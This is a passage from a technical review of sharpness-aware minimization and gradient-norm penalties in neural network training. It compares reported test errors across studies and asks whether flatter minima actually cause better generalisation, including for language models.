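The rows compare equal numbers of passes, which gives SAM twice the compute. When compute is equalised by comparing 100 passes with SAM to 200 without it, ResNet-50 has slightly higher error with SAM (22.5% against 22.3%), but ResNet-152 still has lower error (19.2% against 20.3%). When 200 passes with SAM are compared to 400 without it, all three networks have lower error with SAM, because by 400 passes of standard training ResNet-50 has stopped improving and the two larger networks overfit.

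The largest gains came when some training labels were wrong. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 84.8% to 95.1%, and with 80% flipped it raised accuracy from 26.2% to 77.9%. Mixup reached 93.0% and 70.2% at the same noise levels. Performance depended heavily on the radius ρ. In a variant that trains a network and then retrains on its predicted labels, with 60% of the original labels flipped, the error was 47.1% at ρ = 0.05 and 8.7% at ρ = 0.1. Foret and colleagues chose the radius using correctly labelled images, which people with noisy data may not have.

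They also checked whether SAM led to a flatter minimum. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. They removed batch normalisation from this network because it makes the Hessian hard to interpret, so these values don't describe the networks that gave the main test errors. Part of the fall could also come from rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged.

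### Penalising the gradient norm directly

Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of their gradient-norm penalty through the mixing weight α, which is 0 for standard training and 1 for SAM. On CIFAR-100, their wide residual network had a test error of 18.99% with standard training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with a tuned α. The corresponding errors for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet were 21.97%, 21.02% and 20.53%.

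The best α was usually about 0.8. Some advantage over SAM is expected, because they first tuned the radius for SAM and then also tried nine values of α.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GAM, penalises the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood of the current weights instead of the norm at the weights themselves. On CIFAR-100, GAM alone did about as well as SAM, and combining them did better than either. A ResNet-18 trained with GAM also had a Hessian with a smaller largest eigenvalue and a smaller trace than one trained with SAM or standard training. GAM's extra gradients require a lot of computation, but using GAM in one step out of ten worked about as well as using it in every step and added less than 25% to the computation.

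Zhang and colleagues write that GAM improved every model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in their own results GAM raised the CIFAR-10 error of a wide residual network from 2.86% to 3.17% when used with one strong form of augmentation.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose a version of SAM that increases ρ when the linear approximation of the loss becomes more accurate and decreases it when the approximation becomes less accurate. The table shows test errors on CIFAR-100 for the wide residual network that all four studies used.

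| Study | Standard | SAM | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | 18.8% | 16.5% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% (tuned penalty) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18.60% | 16.59% | 16.55% (GAM), 15.69% (GAM with SAM) |
| Deng and Pang | 17.44% | 15.29% | 15.08% (adjusted radius) |

SAM's gain is between 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points every time, so the result is well replicated, whatever explains it. The differences between SAM and its successors are smaller and more sensitive to tuning.

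SAM did worse than standard training in some runs with VGG16, an older convolutional network without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10 with cutout, an augmentation that hides part of each image, Zhao and colleagues report errors of 5.31% for standard training, 6.17% for SAM and 5.19% for their penalty. SAM failed to train at the learning rate that suited standard training best, for every radius they tried, so they had to lower it. SAM's higher error may come from the lower learning rate, so it is weak evidence about flat solutions. Training failed so often that they report the best single run for each method. With batch normalisation, the failures mostly disappeared and SAM beat standard training again.

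### Too strong a penalty

A stronger penalty on the gradient norm does not always improve generalisation, which suggests that a small gradient norm is not good in itself. Zhao and colleagues tried values of α from 1.1 to 2. The gradient norm fell faster as α rose, and at α = 2 it dropped almost to zero right after training began. The test error rose as soon as the norm began to fall quickly. The runs ended with different test errors although all their gradient norms were close to zero.

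A one-weight example shows how this can happen. Near the top of a hill the loss is −½cw², with c > 0. Plain gradient descent moves away from w = 0. The gradient norm is c|w|, so with a penalty of strength β the loss becomes

−½cw² + βc|w|,

which has a local minimum at w = 0. Any starting point closer than β leads back to the top of the hill. In Zhao and colleagues' notation β = αρ, so the trap grows with α. Large networks have many points where the gradient vanishes but the loss is high, and a strong penalty makes such points attractive. SAM has the same weakness at α = 1. According to Deng and Pang, earlier studies found that it can take longer than standard training to leave saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

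### Implicit gradient regularisation

Ordinary gradient descent already contains a weak gradient-norm penalty. In 2020, Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows the continuous path of steepest descent on a slightly different loss,

L_S(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L_S(w)‖².

The extra term comes from the finite length of each step. Suppose the weights moved continuously with velocity −g. The gradient would change along the way, and after time η a second-order Taylor expansion puts the weights at

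w − ηg + ½η²Hg.

A gradient descent step ends at w − ηg. For the continuous path to end there too, it needs an extra velocity of −½ηHg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so this extra velocity is the negative gradient of (η/4)‖g‖².

The penalty is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't change which weights fit the data. It changes which of them training reaches. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², continuous descent keeps a² − b² constant. A gradient step of finite length multiplies it by exactly

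1 − η²(ab − 1)².

Larger steps therefore bring a and b closer to balance before ab reaches 1, and balanced solutions are flatter. But in this network the flatter solution computes the same function as the sharper one, so the penalty does not improve generalisation.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the result to stochastic gradient descent in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). Averaged over the order of the batches, the implicit penalty is η/4 times the mean squared gradient norm of a batch. That mean includes the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch penalises differences between those gradients more strongly. This could help explain why Keskar and colleagues' small-batch networks generalised better. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly improved test accuracy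 further in both this study and the one it extended.

The approximation requires η times the largest Hessian eigenvalue to be small. In full-batch training that product often rises to about 2, where the terms omitted from the expansion are no longer negligible.

The implicit penalty also fades near a minimum, while SAM's does not. The implicit penalty adds ½ηHg to each step, which shrinks with the gradient. SAM adds ρHĝ, where ĝ always has length 1. The two terms are the same size when ‖g‖ = 2ρ/η, which is 1 for ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. SAM's term is larger when the gradient norm is below that value.

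### Why the way of computing the penalty matters

A penalty of (γ/2)‖g‖² adds γHg to the gradient at each step. Double backpropagation computes Hg exactly by differentiating the gradient. A finite difference approximates it by subtracting the gradient at w from the gradient at w + εg and dividing by ε. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found that the finite difference takes less compute and leads to better generalisation than double backpropagation. For a network with L layers, a training step needs about 6L matrix multiplications with the finite difference and 9L with double backpropagation. In their ResNets, double backpropagation took more than twice as long.

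In a search over the penalty strength γ and the step size ε, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation reached a best accuracy of 87.0% with the forward difference and 86.3% with double backpropagation, the exact method. A backward difference, which takes its second gradient downhill at w − εg, reached 86.2%. The forward difference's best result is slightly inflated because it was chosen from more settings than the exact method's. But the backward difference had just as many settings and did no better than the exact method.

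For a quadratic loss, all three methods agree because the curvature is the same everywhere. For other losses, the exact method uses the curvature at w alone, while the forward difference averages it along the line from w to w + εg. The best step size was about 0.1, which is far too large for the forward difference to approximate Hg well. The forward difference seems to help because it samples the loss some distance uphill from w, as SAM does.

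The difference between the exact penalty and its finite-difference approximation is especially large in ReLU networks. Suppose the loss has slope 1 when a weight w is negative and slope 3 when it is positive, a kink that a ReLU can produce. At w = −0.02 the second derivative is zero, so the exact penalty has no effect. A finite difference with a step of 0.05 crosses the kink and gives a curvature of (3 − 1)/0.05 = 40.

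In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi found that gradient penalties are sensitive to the activation function and work better with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, than with ReLU itself. They trace this to the part of each example's Hessian that depends on the remaining error, (f − y)∇²f, which contains the second derivative of the activation function. Many analyses drop this term because it vanishes at a perfect fit, but it is not zero during training.

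This may be one reason why double backpropagation did worse in Karakida and colleagues' ReLU networks. It cannot be the only reason, because the backward difference can also cross kinks yet had no advantage.

### A solvable case

Karakida and colleagues explain the advantage of evaluating the gradient uphill using a diagonal linear network, a linear model that writes each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. Training from small weights ends close to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse, while training from large weights ends close to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

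They prove that a gradient-norm penalty acts like a smaller starting point. For weak penalties, it multiplies the effective starting size of each weight by approximately

exp( −γ(c₀ + εc₁ + ε²c₂) ),

where c₀ and c₁ are not negative. A forward difference (ε > 0) with a moderate step therefore strengthens the preference for sparse solutions, and a backward difference (ε < 0) weakens it. The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect fit and that its total loss along the way stays bounded.

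They tested this on a problem with 100 inputs, 50 examples and a sparse true answer. Longer uphill steps lowered both the test loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, until they were so long that training diverged. Flatness and generalisation improved together because the true answer was sparse, but with dense data one could have improved without the other.

The same paper shows that flooding, a method its inventors did not design as a gradient penalty, contains one. Flooding stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level b by stepping uphill whenever the loss is under b. An uphill step from w leads to w + ηg, and if the loss is then above b, the next step goes downhill from there. The net movement is

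−η[∇L_S(w + ηg) − ∇L_S(w)],

which is exactly a step on the gradient-norm penalty with a forward difference.

### Whether lower sharpness causes the gain

These comparisons show that SAM causes the gain, but not that it does so by lowering sharpness. SAM changes the direction of every step, which also changes the noise in training, the norm of the weights, the confidence of the outputs and how closely the network fits its training data. Any of these changes could lower the test error while sharpness falls as a side effect.

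Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations for better generalisation by lowering sharpness in several ways that have different side effects. If equal reductions in sharpness always improved generalisation equally, lower sharpness would be the likely cause. The available experiments do not fit that pattern, although each of them can be disputed.

SAM's gradient calculation omits a second-order term that accounts for how the uphill step depends on the weights. When Foret and colleagues included this term, test error rose. If SAM works because it minimises its stated objective, following that objective more exactly should have improved the results.

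But the cruder update may have produced the flatter network, as Wen and colleagues' theory would predict. Karakida and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their approximate penalty outperformed the exact one too, and longer uphill steps gave flatter solutions in the solvable case. Foret and colleagues did not report the curvature of the two networks, which would have tested this explanation.

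SAM generalises better when it computes a separate uphill move for each small group of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) that neither the robust-loss theorem nor convergence to flat minima explains this, because both concern the loss on the whole training set.

A reasonable defence of flatness is that the relevant quantity is m-sharpness, and that small groups help because they make SAM lower the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue. But this defence changes the hypothesis, and it works only close to a perfect fit, where m-sharpness reflects curvature and not the size of the individual gradients.

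Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer a different explanation in the case of diagonal linear networks. They prove that SAM is biased towards sparser solutions than gradient descent is, and that small groups strengthen this bias. When all inputs have the same scale, the sparsest solutions in this sense also have the lowest trace, so this model can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found several cases in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue did not predict generalisation. SAM lowered the eigenvalue at every batch size but did not improve generalisation when the batches were large. Very high dropout also lowered the eigenvalue but made generalisation worse. Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

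These results are strong evidence against the largest eigenvalue as the cause, but weaker evidence against the trace. SAM should lower the trace mainly when batches are small, so if the trace is the cause, SAM's benefit should disappear as batch size grows. The dropout result is less convincing, because too much dropout stops a network from fitting its training data.

If a lower Hessian trace improves generalisation, adding random noise to the weights during training should help, because the average rise in loss under such noise is proportional to the trace. Dauphin and colleagues report that weight noise often fails to bring the benefits of SAM. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length, and the network generalised less well than with standard SAM.

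The random move is a weak test, because a random direction in a network with millions of weights hardly raises the loss at ρ = 0.05. Dauphin and colleagues argue that noise in general penalises the whole Hessian, including the part with ∇²f, which they link to the network's exploration of new features. When they penalised only the other part, ∇f∇fᵀ, performance was similar to a gradient penalty's. So the benefit may depend on which part of the curvature a method lowers. An exact penalty that misses the kinks in ReLU may likewise fail to lower sharpness over any realistic distance, so its poor results in their ReLU experiments do not show that lower sharpness is useless.

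A method that penalises curvature without SAM's uphill step would be a cleaner test. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, derive one from an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue,

largest eigenvalue ≤ mean of the eigenvalues + √(k − 1) × their standard deviation.

The mean and the standard deviation depend only on the traces of H and H². Both traces have exact formulas, so the direction in which the limit falls fastest can also be computed. Networks trained this way ended up as flat as those trained with SAM. The formulas cover only networks with one hidden layer and two classes, which are much simpler than the image classifiers for which SAM's gains need explaining.

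### Stability and the choice of radius

If lower sharpness caused the gain, a larger radius should flatten the network and improve its accuracy, at least up to a point. Deng and Pang examined this theoretically and in 900 trained networks.

Their theory concerns which minima SAM can stay near without being thrown out by the noise in its steps. They prove that such a minimum satisfies

largest eigenvalue ≤ ( bΓ / (2ρη²) )^(1/3),

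where b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the expected gradient norm. The proof assumes squared error, a perfect fit, a model that is linear in its weights near the minimum, and a full gradient much smaller than the gradients of single examples. With b = 128 and η = ρ = 0.1, the bound is 40 when Γ = 1. It is stricter than the familiar stability limit of 2/η = 20 only if Γ is below 0.125.

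According to the formula, a larger ρ would force SAM into flatter minima only if Γ stayed the same. But SAM keeps overshooting the bottom of a valley, and a larger ρ makes it overshoot further. In the example valley L = ½(100x² + y²), doubling ρ doubles the distance from the bottom and therefore the gradient norm, so the ratio Γ/ρ and the bound stay the same.

The experiments are more convincing than the bound, and they show clearly that SAM's radius controls sharpness, as measured by the largest eigenvalue. They covered a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, combining five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. In all 50 combinations of network, batch size and learning rate, the largest eigenvalue tended to fall as the radius grew, and 49 of the 50 rank correlations were statistically significant.

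Accuracy could fall when the radius became too large, although the eigenvalue generally kept shrinking. Deng and Pang also pooled all the runs and found rank correlations of 0.905 and 0.907 between peak test accuracy and (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), the part of the bound that depends on the training settings. A higher value of this quantity means a looser limit on sharpness, so the settings that should allow sharper minima tended to have higher accuracy. This is the opposite of what the flat-minima idea predicts, but Deng and Pang describe the association as strong without discussing its direction.

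Noisy training may explain the pooled result. The quantity is smallest for small batches, high learning rates and large radii, and combining all three may make training too noisy to fit the data well. The quantity is also a prediction of sharpness from the settings, and measuring the eigenvalue would have been more informative. Still, the experiment shows that lowering sharpness further does not reliably improve accuracy, even when SAM is used to lower it.

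Moderate changes in sharpness fit the hypothesis better. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 291 with standard training, 167 with SAM and 151 with the adjusted radius, while accuracy was 79.9%, 81.1% and 81.6% respectively. This order is consistent with a causal role for sharpness, but a common cause of lower sharpness and higher accuracy would also produce it.

### Language models

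An early study of language models, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021), fine-tuned public models of several sizes with and without SAM. SAM improved the scores at every size. A faster version of SAM took about 1.2 times as long as standard training, down from about 2 times.

*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) found SAM ineffective for training language models to predict text. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss depends on how the logits respond to the weights and how the loss responds to the logits. SAM's uphill move changes both. The paper argues that in language models, SAM lowers sharpness mainly by manipulating the logits, without making the function simpler. Overconfidence can likewise lower sharpness in classifiers without simplifying the function.

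The paper's remedy, Functional-SAM, applies the uphill move only when computing how the logits respond to the weights. With this change and a preconditioner that rescales the uphill move, the generalisation benefit returned at several model sizes. This is some of the best evidence on whether lower sharpness causes better generalisation, because it distinguishes two ways of lowering sharpness. The reduction helped when the method acted on the function but not when it came from the logits, so low sharpness alone is not enough to produce the gain.

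The 2026 pretraining experiments by Watts and colleagues are consistent with this. SAM reduced forgetting but did not improve the loss on held-out text before fine-tuning. The SAM-trained models also lost less performance when random noise was added to their weights, so they were flatter on average.

Another, simpler reason to expect little from SAM in pretraining is that language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times. When every batch is new, the training loss is an estimate of the population loss, so there is almost no generalisation gap for flatness to reduce. The CIFAR networks, by contrast, passed through the same 50,000 images 200 times or more. Training language models for many passes over a small body of text, with both SAM and Functional-SAM, would show whether the weak results come from the logits or from the lack of a gap.
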